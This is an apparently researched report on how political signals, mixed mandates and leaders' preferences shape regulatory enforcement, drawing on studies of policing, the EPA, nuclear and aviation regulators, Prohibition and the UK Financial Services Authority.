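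This remains the most direct test of whether rhetoric changes what federal enforcers do, but presidents rarely talk without also acting. When Reagan called for a national crusade against drugs in September 1986, federal spending on drug enforcement had already tripled since 1981, and a law with new mandatory minimum sentences followed within weeks. Prosecutors who filed more drug cases may have been responding to the money or the law rather than to the speech. US Attorneys are also unusually receptive to the president, who chose them and can fire them, so the result may not carry over to an independent commission or to career inspectors.

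*The Political Responsiveness of Violent Crime Prosecution* (Boldt and Boyd, 2018) uses records from 89 US Attorneys' offices between 1996 and 2011 to examine whether prosecutors pursued or declined the violent-crime matters they received. This decision is less tied to the crime rate, because when crime rises, more matters arrive, but the share that prosecutors pursue need not change. The priorities of the president, Congress and the local public strongly influenced many of these decisions. However, the investigators who bring matters to prosecutors hear the same speeches and may bring different matters because of them, which could also change the share pursued.

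The strongest evidence on rhetoric comes from Donald Trump's campaign rallies in 2015 and 2016, when he held no office. Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf (2023), in *Inflammatory Political Campaigns and Racial Bias in Policing*, used records of 35 million traffic stops and found that the probability that a stopped driver was Black rose by 5.74 percent after a rally. That is an increase of 1.1 percentage points, from about 19 to about 20 of every hundred drivers stopped. The effect appeared immediately and lasted up to 60 days.

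The timing of rallies makes a good test because they took place on many dates and in many places, so a single national event can't account for the pattern. The three economists' 2022 summary, *Black drivers were more likely to be stopped by police after Trump*, also rules out some local explanations. Rallies by Hillary Clinton and Ted Cruz had no such effect, and crash and speed-radar data gave no sign that drivers had changed their behavior. The effect was larger among officers who had shown more racial bias before the rally, and speeches that dwelt on race affected those officers more than speeches about trade or the economy did.

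Trump could not promote or punish any of these officers, so their behavior doesn't fit the model of an agent trying to work out what a principal wants. Grosjean and colleagues think the speeches confirmed some officers' existing views or seemed to authorize them to act on those views. If inspectors respond the same way, a speech attacking red tape would mostly affect those who already found the rules excessive, and the conduct of a few people would change much more than the agency's average.

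Barilari and Zambiasi (2023), in *Political Campaigning, and Racial Discrimination in Arrests for Drugs*, re-examine the war on drugs with a better design. They followed monthly arrests by 1,383 police agencies in 40 states from 1984 to 1990. Federal laws of 1986 and 1988 toughened the penalties for crack cocaine, but local police mostly arrest people for possession under state law, so the federal laws should barely have affected those arrests except as a signal. They compared counties in the same state and year, treating politically competitive counties, where local newspapers carried more war-on-drugs language, as the more exposed group.

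After the 1986 act, arrests of Black people for possessing cocaine or heroin rose 6.6 percent more in the exposed counties. Arrests of white people did not change significantly, and neither did arrests for marijuana, robbery or murder. In a separate comparison of cities that hosted Reagan's rallies, the racial gap in arrests widened by 50 percentage points in the month of the rally and then returned to normal. Electing a Republican mayor had no effect on these arrests, which suggests that the police were not simply following orders from city hall.

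The comparison is valid only if arrests in competitive and safe counties would have followed the same path without the rhetoric. Crack spread unevenly, and if it reached competitive counties sooner, it would explain some of the 6.6 percent. Controls for state and year account for differences between states but not between neighboring counties. The finding on bias also conflicts with the rally study, because the effect was no stronger in counties with a history of slavery or lynching, whereas Grosjean and colleagues found a larger effect in such counties. The evidence that rhetoric changes policing is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it does.

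A police officer can act on a political speech the same afternoon, alone at the roadside. A regulator needs a case file, a supervisor's approval and often a lawyer, and each of these can delay or prevent a response to a political signal. The size and speed of these effects are therefore an upper limit for most regulators. They are hardly a guide to the new AI enforcers, because an office that sends a few dozen formal requests a year doesn't make the thousands of similar decisions that these methods need.

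### Close elections and swing states

Elections offer another way to address the causal problem. *Street-Level Political Controls over Federal Bureaucracy* (Scholz, Twombly and Headrick, 1991) examined workplace safety enforcement in New York counties from 1976 to 1985. Although the Occupational Safety and Health Administration is a federal agency, its enforcement was more active in counties where Democrats were stronger among local elected officials. However, counties that elect Democrats may differ in other ways that affect enforcement, such as having more unionized workers who report hazards.

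*Parties, politics, and regulation* (Innes and Mitra, 2015) addresses that objection by using close races for the House of Representatives. When a candidate wins by a few votes, luck largely decides which party takes the seat, so districts that barely elected a Republican should otherwise resemble those that barely elected a Democrat. Any later difference in enforcement is then probably due to the winner. The study examined Clean Air Act inspections of individual plants between 1989 and 2005 and found that inspection rates fell significantly in the first year after a new Republican took office. The method doesn't measure the effect in safe districts, which most members of Congress represent. It also doesn't show how new members influenced inspectors, over whom a single representative has no authority.

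Party labels predict enforcement less reliably in the states. *The politics of environmental enforcement*, which covers the federal hazardous waste law, finds that inspection rates were lower under Democratic governors than under Republican ones, while punitive actions were about as frequent except in the South. Outside the South, then, there were more punitive actions per inspection under Democratic governors. Their agencies may have chosen targets better, in which case judging enforcement by inspection counts alone would reverse the political effect. National leadership may also influence how states compete with one another. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement and found that states responded to one another's laxity as competition for business would predict. For surface mining, this pattern was stronger under Republican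 presidents.

Regulators may favor a place without a speech or an order telling them to. In *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, Gulen and Myers (2018) asked whether the EPA is more lenient with facilities in battleground states, which neither party reliably wins in presidential elections. They compared Clean Water Act records from 1976 to 2014 for 11,398 facilities near the borders between battleground and other states. Regulators found violations at 10.9 percent of the battleground facilities each year and at 22.8 percent of those across the border.

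Some of that gap could reflect differences between the facilities. Gulen and Myers therefore tracked the same facilities as their states gained or lost battleground status, and the estimated effect fell to 5.9 percentage points, about half the raw gap. Violation rates dropped when a state became competitive and rose when it no longer was. The effect varied little with the president's party or with how close the next election was.

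The gap came almost entirely from states that run the permit program themselves under EPA supervision. States where the EPA ran the program directly showed no significant difference, although there were few of them. The EPA seems to have been lenient mainly in how it oversaw the states. The published version, *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (Gulen and Myers, 2024), adds that battleground facilities had looser permit limits, which accounts for part of the gap. A plant that may legally discharge more will break its permit less often, however strict the inspector is, so an audit of inspections and fines alone would miss this favor.

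### Companies send signals too

Regulators also take signals from the companies they regulate. Gordon and Hafer (2005) argue in *Flexing Muscle* that a company's political spending shows a regulator how hard the company would fight an adverse decision. An agency with limited staff may prefer to pursue companies that won't take the dispute to Congress. In Gordon and Hafer's model, large donors comply less than small ones, yet the agency monitors them less. They tested this on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated reactors and found that inspectors paid less attention to plants whose owners spent more on politics.

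The prediction about compliance is harder to confirm, because an agency that inspects big political spenders less will find fewer of their violations. Some plants might get fewer inspections because they are safer. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* also presents systematic evidence that firms use their ties to politicians to obtain lenient treatment from the EPA.

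Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle (2026), in *Persuasion in the Political Marketplace*, followed EPA fines at more than 8,000 facilities over 12 years and found that a company's own lobbying of the agency did not significantly reduce its fines. When competitors lobbied more, facilities that handled large amounts of toxic chemicals were more likely to be fined, and facilities that handled little were less likely. Barber and colleagues infer that companies report one another's violations and that the EPA uses the tips to concentrate on dangerous sites. An EPA official confirmed to them that companies report their rivals. The data record how much companies spent on lobbying but not what they told the agency.

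The nuclear and EPA results may both be right. A company's spending could deter inspectors from looking closely but help the company little once they find a violation. Reactor owners in the years Gordon and Hafer studied also had less reason to inform on each other than competing chemical makers do.

### How much, how fast, and against what resistance

| Signal | Change in enforcement | Speed and duration |
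|---|---|---|
| Trump's campaign rallies (Grosjean and colleagues) | Black drivers' share of traffic stops up 5.7 percent | Immediate, for up to 60 days |
| Presidential rhetoric on drugs (Barilari and Zambiasi) | Arrests of Black people for cocaine or heroin up 6.6 percent in exposed counties | After the 1986 act |
| New Republican representative (Innes and Mitra) | Fewer clean-air inspections | First year in office |
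| State becomes a battleground (Gulen and Myers) | Violation rate down 5.9 percentage points | After the election, with little change over the four-year cycle |
| New agency heads (Wood and Waterman) | Output shifted at seven agencies, more than after any other political tool | Within the first Reagan years |
| Deep budget cut at the EPA (Wood) | Clean-air enforcement fell | When the fiscal year began, until the agency's head resigned |

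The best-identified effects are modest but can still matter. For facilities on the border, the effect of 5.9 percentage points is about a quarter of the violation rate outside the battleground states. The effects of rhetoric are smaller in most places, and in the one study that tracks them daily, they faded within two months unless the speaker returned. Lasting shifts came from personnel and funding, or from a standing political interest such as a state's electoral importance.

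Enforcement can loosen faster than it can tighten, because a prosecutor can drop a case quickly, while a new one requires witnesses, documents and often a grand jury. Billings (2026) reports a ProPublica analysis which found that the Justice Department declined to prosecute nearly 11,000 cases in February 2025, within weeks of Attorney General Pam Bondi's arrival. The department closed more than 23,000 cases in the first six months of Trump's second term as it moved resources to immigration. Prosecutors also drop weak cases under every president, so these totals alone overstate the effect of politics.

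Agencies resisted political pressure best when they had money, committed staff and superiors who disagreed with each other. The EPA had all three in early 1981. Once Congress had approved Reagan's budget cuts, the EPA's staff had fewer resources and could no longer hope that one branch would protect them from the other. The agency's freedom shrank when the president and Congress agreed, as Hammond and Knott's model of divided superiors would predict. It recovered in 1983, when Congress turned against the president's appointees.

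## What happens when one agency must both promote and police an industry?

When Reagan's appointees wanted less enforcement, the EPA's staff could point to statutes that required them to protect the air. Officials with a mixed mandate have a weaker defense, because the law also requires them to help the industry they police. Three US agencies had such mandates until politicians took away some or all of their promotional work, usually after a disaster.

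### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the weapons program, both to encourage the peaceful use of atomic energy and to protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, attributes Congress's urgency more to fear of falling behind the Soviet Union than to a need for electricity.

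In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, with the application still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking in August. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. On August 2 it issued a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program."

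The utilities still had to settle the safety questions before running the reactor, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. Congress had meanwhile made the experts' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. Its staff had also considered splitting the AEC but advised against it because they thought a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people.

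By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on emergency cooling systems. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break in the cooling system. The model core was nine inches long and a power reactor's is 144, so the tests raised doubts about real systems without proving they would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were demanding faster licensing, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support its breeder program. It had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to work on breeders.

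Walker suggests that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts a similar bias toward construction, because new reactors are easy to count, while a safety question that officials never pursued leaves little trace. But in June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases about a hundredfold, and the industry protested. That October a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry groups not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles. Schlesinger changed the agency's priorities without any change in its statute, although the public's distrust continued.

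The split was partly meant to promote nuclear power. After the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could license nuclear plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

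The NRC did the same licensing work as before, but officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer overrule its safety decisions so easily. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

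### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress chose a milder remedy for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), changing its statute but keeping the agency intact. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 had directed the FAA both to regulate air safety and to encourage and foster civil aviation. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, after old oxygen generators that a contractor had improperly packed caused a fire in the cargo hold.

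The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. In 1988 it had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in cargo holds of this kind, but the FAA had decided the cost was too high. In February 1996, FAA staff had also suggested that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet, but the airline kept flying until June. Critics blamed the dual mandate, but a regulator with no duty to promote aviation might also have rejected expensive equipment, because many agencies have to weigh the cost of their rules.

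Later that year Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and dropped the word "promoting" from its duties, although the agency still had to encourage and develop civil aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final bill wrote that they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not mean to require any change in the FAA's organization or functions.

The FAA did require fire protection in these cargo holds in 1998, but the crash alone could explain that. Its relations with the industry remained close. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized an overly collaborative relationship between FAA managers and Southwest Airlines, which had flown 46 planes without required checks for cracks. In a 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people, a House committee faulted the FAA for leaving too much of the safety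 review to Boeing employees. Both failures occurred without a statutory duty to promote aviation. The FAA relied on the companies for information and labor, and the 1996 amendment did not reduce that reliance.

### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt gave the Minerals Management Service (MMS) a mixed mandate when he created it by order in 1982. The agency was to collect royalties on oil and gas from federal land, lease offshore tracts to oil companies, and regulate the drilling there. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act required the Interior Department to balance energy development against protecting people and the environment.

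The department's inspector general described close ties between the regulator and its industry. A 2008 report found that nine employees in a royalty program had accepted meals, parties and trips from oil companies. A May 2010 report found that staff at an inspection office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted lunches, sports tickets, and hunting and fishing trips until 2007. Many inspectors had grown up with the people they inspected and worked on the same platforms.

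The Lake Charles report came out a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled. Many commentators blamed the agency's design, reasoning that strict inspectors would slow production and so reduce the royalties the agency collected. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the agency's breakup on May 19, and by October 2011 three separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

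The new safety bureau did not quickly become a better regulator. In its 2016 review, *Restructuring Has Not Addressed Long-Standing Oversight Deficiencies*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster. The bureau issued stricter rules on controlling wells in 2016, under President Obama, and loosened them in 2019, under President Trump, although its organization had not changed.

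### Do regulators with two jobs perform worse?

People study these three agencies because they failed, so we can't learn from them about agencies that combined the same roles without trouble. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation that became a 2017 book, uses a wider sample. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded almost every federal program with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Carrigan took the part of each grade that measured whether a program had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100, and matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies. Each agency's score was the average of its programs' scores, weighted by funding. An agency with a $300 million program scoring 60 and a $100 million program scoring 40 would get 55.

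| Agency's programs | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of program scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap remained about as large after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leanings or the department it belonged to. Agencies with both roles seem to have done both jobs equally badly, since their regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and their other programs 48.2. The usual story about the MMS would suggest instead that such agencies neglect their regulatory work.

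The grades have weaknesses. Officials working for President George W. Bush assigned them, and agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher. The grades measure whether a program met its own goals, not whether those goals were good, and a review for the Cato Institute notes that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while damaging an industry. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The comparison also can't show that the dual role caused the low scores, because politicians may combine jobs that would be hard to do well even separately.

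Carrigan thinks combined agencies struggle partly because the jobs they combine depend on each other, so staff have to coordinate work with conflicting goals. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies.

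### Why the dual role may not explain the oil spill

Carrigan doubts that collecting royalties made the MMS a weak safety regulator. Watt created the agency because two bureaus had previously shared responsibility for offshore oil, which caused turf disputes and delays and left large sums in royalties uncollected. The MMS ran revenue collection and offshore oversight as almost separate organizations so that neither would crowd out the other. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff in Louisiana. They communicated so badly that the offshore staff didn't pass oil companies' corrected production figures on to the people checking royalties.

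Most criticism of the MMS concerned its revenue work. From 1986 to 2009, GAO published 34 reports mainly about revenue and only seven mainly about offshore energy. This is evidence against the view that the MMS sacrificed safety to raise money, because an agency that did so should at least have been good at raising money. But poor royalty collection shows up in the accounts every year, whereas weak drilling oversight may show up only after a disaster, so the small number of reports on offshore safety could mean that nobody was looking.

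As critics pointed out, the MMS could pay for its own operations with part of its income from oil companies. But that money came from rent on leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance, so going easy on a working rig would not have increased the agency's funding. Congress had cut the budget for offshore regulation by 24 percent over about 15 years before this arrangement began, and the budget then rose by 28 percent between 1997 and 2009. Understaffing may therefore explain more of the weak oversight than any wish to collect royalties.

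The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss, because one division did both jobs for the same oil companies. Carrigan agrees that this division emphasized drilling over safety and environmental protection, but argues that it was responding to politicians and a public who wanted more oil. If he is right, the dual role made it easier to favor drilling, but the pressure to do so came from outside the agency.

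### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2024

The NRC is the best long-term test of a split, because it has been separate from its promotional counterpart for more than 50 years. Gordon and Hafer's study of its inspections suggests that the separation did not fully protect it from industry influence. But its critics mostly accuse it of excessive caution, and they have persuaded both parties in Congress.

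The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to commit the agency to regulating efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a mission of protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. This mission is much weaker than the AEC's old duty to encourage the industry, since the NRC doesn't fund or build reactors, but under it a slow or needless refusal is a failure.

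President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, went much further. It required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. It also called for a lighter inspection program and for reducing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had warned about the Detroit reactor in 1956, to the minimum the law allows. On June 13 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, without giving a cause. In July E&E News reported that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, had told NRC leaders they would be expected to "rubber stamp" reactors already tested by the Energy or Defense departments. The Energy Department succeeded the half of the AEC that developed reactors, so the plan would return part of the safety judgment to an agency that promotes them.

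Licensing has become faster, but not all of the change is due to these signals. The NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's small reactor six days after the order, too soon for the order to have sped up the review. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the construction permit followed in March 2026. The order may have helped, but so may the ADVANCE Act and the company's long discussions with the NRC before it applied.

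The effects on enforcement are harder to judge, because a lighter inspection program will probably find fewer violations even if the plants are no safer. The deadlines also reward speed over a careful check of the design, and outsiders can measure speed much more easily than they can judge how careful the check was.

### Can a regulator be too careful?

A safety agency with no promotional duty gets the blame for accidents but little credit for the electricity a plant would have produced, so it may regulate too strictly. Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a critical essay on the Three Mile Island inquiries, objects that the investigators assumed an accident with no detectable radiation harm to the public was intolerable. Replacing nuclear power with coal does cause detectable harm. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two nuclear plants amid closer NRC scrutiny, and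 coal plants made up the lost output. Severnini (2017) found that average birth weight fell by about 5 percent where coal pollution rose most.

Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The shutdown raised electricity prices, and people used less heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. This supports the case against excess caution, but it also supports strict regulation. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and an accident at one badly protected plant led to the shutdown of dozens of others. AEC officials had worried in the 1950s that a single accident could set the industry back for years.

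Slow licensing also only partly explains why the United States has built so few reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and utilities have finished two of them. The owners gave up on the rest mainly because of high construction costs, cheap natural gas and weak demand. Safety rules add to construction costs, so the NRC is partly responsible, but faster licensing would not have saved most of these projects.

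### When to split and when to combine

Splitting an agency is most useful when its jobs give officials conflicting goals toward the same companies and staff can do each job without much information from the other. Collecting royalties and inspecting rigs required fairly little shared information, and the Interior Department separated them in about four months. Separating leasing from safety took almost a year and a half because both relied on the same environmental studies and staff.

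Keeping two jobs in one agency makes more sense when one produces information that the other needs. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, used this argument to defend the Fed's role in supervising banks, and Congress largely agreed. An agency that keeps both jobs can put them in separate units, as the MMS did, but it has to make sure the units still share what they know. The EU's AI Office is a difficult case because its informal talks with companies serve both its jobs.

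*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) treats a regulator's relationship with its political overseers as a separate choice from how it divides its work. Splitting promotion from safety enforcement helps most if the safety agency's leaders can refuse requests from politicians who want the industry to grow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own statute and no duty to promote reactors, but the president who wanted more reactors could still set its deadlines and fire a commissioner.

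## What happens when leaders want less enforcement than the law requires?

Repealing a law takes a majority in the legislature and usually a public argument. Leaders who dislike a law can achieve some of the same effect by cutting its enforcers' budget, requiring them to get more approvals, or appointing people who share the leaders' doubts. American politicians did this with alcohol in the 1920s and with pollution in the early 1980s. British ministers did something milder with banking before 2008, and the US government has been doing it with pollution again since March 2025. The total number of cases is a poor measure of whether leaders are weakening enforcement, because it rose in two of these four episodes.

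### Prohibition, 1920 to 1933

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks in the United States from January 1920. The Volstead Act, which put the ban into effect, defined any drink with at least half a percent alcohol as intoxicating. Congress made the Treasury responsible for enforcement. Andrew Mellon, its secretary from 1921, had owned part of a whiskey distillery. Congress funded about 1,500 to 3,000 agents for the whole country. The enforcement bureau's annual budget rose from about $4.4 million to $13.4 million over the decade.

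President Calvin Coolidge wanted a small federal government and expected the states to do most of the policing of Prohibition, since the Eighteenth Amendment gave them power to enforce it too. Even the Anti-Saloon League, which had led the campaign for Prohibition, had thought $5 million a year would be enough. But many states didn't do their share. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923. In the mid-1920s all the states together spent less than $700,000 a year on enforcing Prohibition, about an eighth of what they spent on enforcing fish and game laws.

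Until 1927, politicians could give people jobs as Prohibition agents without a civil service examination. By the middle of 1930, the Prohibition service had made about 18,000 appointments and dismissed about 1,600 people for cause. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), which President Herbert Hoover had ordered, cited a decade of prosecutions for conspiracies that sometimes involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities.

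Despite weak support, federal liquor cases rose from under 30,000 in fiscal year 1921 to more than 50,000 a year by the end of the decade. The country had roughly 150 federal trial judges, so each would have had to finish more than 300 liquor cases a year, or more than one every working day, on top of their other cases. Instead, the courts cleared their backlogs by accepting guilty pleas in bulk in exchange for light punishment, and some districts held "bargain days" to do this. Cases that waited for trial grew weaker as witnesses forgot or disappeared, and they delayed ordinary civil suits.

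The attorney general's annual reports show that guilty pleas produced about half of all federal convictions in 1908, 72 percent in 1916 and nearly 90 percent in 1925. Prohibition explains only part of the increase, because the share was already rising before the ban. The share stayed high after the ban ended.

Hoover tried to reverse the political signal by pushing for stricter enforcement of Prohibition. In March 1929, two days before he took office, Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first illegal sale of liquor from six months to five years. Time reported that early proposals from his commission included moving enforcement from the Treasury to the Justice Department and sparing petty offenders the "cumbersome procedure of indictment and trial by jury". The second proposal would have made it easier to process the small cases that were crowding the courts. Congress moved the Prohibition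 Bureau to the Justice Department in 1930.

The commission's final report opposed repeal but described a law that was not working. Hoover (1931) praised the report for recognizing the gains already made. Voters disagreed, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition in December 1933.

Coolidge was wrong to trust the states to enforce Prohibition. His low spending on enforcement is easier to defend, because it isn't clear that any budget Congress would have passed could have made the law work. The Wickersham Commission had extensive information about drinking in homes, clubs and hotels, including at parties given by people of high standing. Tougher sentences and a new department did not change this drinking in the three years they were in place.

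### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981 to 1984

Anne Gorsuch became head of the EPA in May 1981. She believed that the agency sued too readily, that negotiation would get companies to comply faster, and that the states should do more of the work. The administration also wanted to spare industry costs. That summer she abolished the agency's Office of Enforcement and moved its lawyers into the separate offices that ran the air, water and waste programs. She reorganized enforcement again within months, so staff repeatedly had to find out who could approve a case.

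The EPA's workforce fell from about 13,100 in fiscal 1980 to about 10,800 in 1983, or 17 percent. The number of civil cases it referred to the Justice Department, which files the agency's lawsuits, fell faster:

| Fiscal year | Civil cases referred |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 210 |
| 1981 | 118 |
| 1982 | 112 |
| 1983 | 165 |
| 1984 | 251 |

Wood's monthly data seem to contradict this, because they show clean-air enforcement staying high well into 1981. The most likely explanation is that the two series count different things. Regional staff could keep inspecting plants and citing them for violations without much help from Washington, but a referral had to pass through the headquarters that Gorsuch was reorganizing.

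Companies also received the signal directly. In December 1981, representatives of Thriftway, a small refiner in New Mexico, met Gorsuch to ask for relief from limits on lead in gasoline, which the agency was considering relaxing. They left believing that she would not enforce the limits against them, even though the rule had not changed.

The reversal came from a different program, Superfund. The law that created it in December 1980 had given the EPA $1.6 billion to clean up toxic waste sites and the power to make polluters pay. House committees began to investigate whether officials were being lenient with the companies responsible and timing cleanup grants to influence elections. On President Reagan's instructions, Gorsuch refused to hand over documents, and in December 1982 the House voted to hold her in contempt of Congress. Reagan fired Rita Lavelle, who ran the Superfund program, in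 February 1983, and Gorsuch resigned in March. A jury later convicted Lavelle of lying to Congress.

Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first administrator in 1970. Ruckelshaus also thought states should lead on most cases, but he argued that they could do so only if companies feared something worse than state enforcement. He called the EPA the "gorilla in the closet". His account of cooperation was better than Gorsuch's, because a company has little reason to negotiate with a state that nobody is backing up.

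Civil referrals passed their 1980 level in fiscal 1984, about a year and a half after Gorsuch left. They rose to 372 in 1988 and were 364 in 1989, according to *EPA's Environmental Enforcement in the 1990s*. Rebuilding the staff took longer. The workforce didn't exceed its 1980 size until 1987, and headcount overstates the recovery because a new lawyer is less useful than the experienced one who left. Criminal enforcement grew throughout this period. The EPA hired its first full-time criminal investigators in 1982, according to the Environmental Law Institute, in the same year that civil referrals reached their lowest point.

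It is harder to say how long deterrence took to return, because nobody measured it well before the cuts. The Government Accountability Office checked the records of 531 large wastewater dischargers from October 1980 to March 1982 and found that about four-fifths had broken their permit limits at least once. Much of that period came before the cuts could have had any effect, so compliance was already poor when Gorsuch arrived.

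Enforcement recovered more slowly under President Biden than it had under Ruckelshaus. Biden took office in 2021 promising tougher enforcement after Trump's first term. A month earlier, the environmental law professor Joel Mintz had warned in *Biden Can Restore the EPA, But It Will Require Steadfast Effort* (Mintz, 2020) that morale among career staff had dropped sharply. Inspections rose from about 3,200 in fiscal 2020, the first year of the pandemic, to about 8,600 in 2024, but court cases did not recover. EDGI (2023) found that the agency concluded about half as many civil cases in fiscal 2022 as it had in an average year from 1994 to 2016. The number concluded in court fell from 115 in 2021 to 60 in 2024. Ruckelshaus had taken over an agency that was suing vigorously three years earlier, whereas lawsuits had been declining for a decade when Biden's appointees arrived.

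### The Financial Services Authority before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated nearly all of Britain's financial industry from 2001 to 2013. The gap between its statute and the political signals it received was narrower than at the EPA. Parliament had told the FSA to protect consumers and maintain confidence in the market while considering the United Kingdom's international competitiveness, but had not specified how closely it should supervise banks.

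British ministers wanted lighter regulation from the Financial Services Authority (FSA). In May 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair said that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to efficient business, and the FSA's chairman wrote to him in protest. That November the finance minister, Gordon Brown, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". They argued that inspecting low-risk firms wastes money and that London was competing with New York for financial business. The argument about waste has some merit, since a regulator that visits every firm equally often will spend too little time on the dangerous ones, but it depends on the regulator knowing which firms those are.

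Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that raised most of its money by borrowing in financial markets instead of from depositors. In early 2006, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel put it under the lightest regime and extended the time between its major reviews from two years to three. Markets stopped lending in August 2007. In September the Bank of England gave it emergency loans, and depositors lined up outside branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalized the bank in February 2008.

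The FSA's own auditors found four failings in its supervision of Northern Rock (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*). Supervisors had not pressed the bank about its weak business model, their managers hadn't checked their work, too few people were assigned to the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it held. Between January 2005 and August 2007, supervisors held eight formal meetings with Northern Rock, compared with dozens with its largest peers. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the standard of supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

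The audit is weak evidence that ministers caused the failure. It described Northern Rock as an extreme case that did not reflect how the FSA supervised other important firms. Varma, a finance professor, wrote that if this was true, a large program of reform made little sense. In its summary of the reforms, the FSA put the blame first on the bank's directors. The FSA's board reaffirmed the approach of setting broad principles and leaving firms to meet them.

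A year later, after several larger banks had needed rescue, the FSA gave a different account. The Turner Review, published in March 2009 by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, described a philosophy that had shaped supervision across the industry. The FSA had assumed that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers judge its risks better than a regulator does. Its supervisors had therefore checked whether a bank had sound procedures and seldom asked whether its business made sense. Turner had told a parliamentary committee in February that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive and had not asked why it wasn't examining banks' business models.

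Turner had joined the FSA after the failures and had some reason to spread the blame. But his explanation fits more of the evidence than the audit's, because supervisors had the same habits at banks that were not extreme cases. It also suggests that ministers had limited influence. Economists and regulators in many countries held the same beliefs about markets, and banks failed in the United States and Germany under different systems. The speeches probably reinforced what FSA officials already thought.

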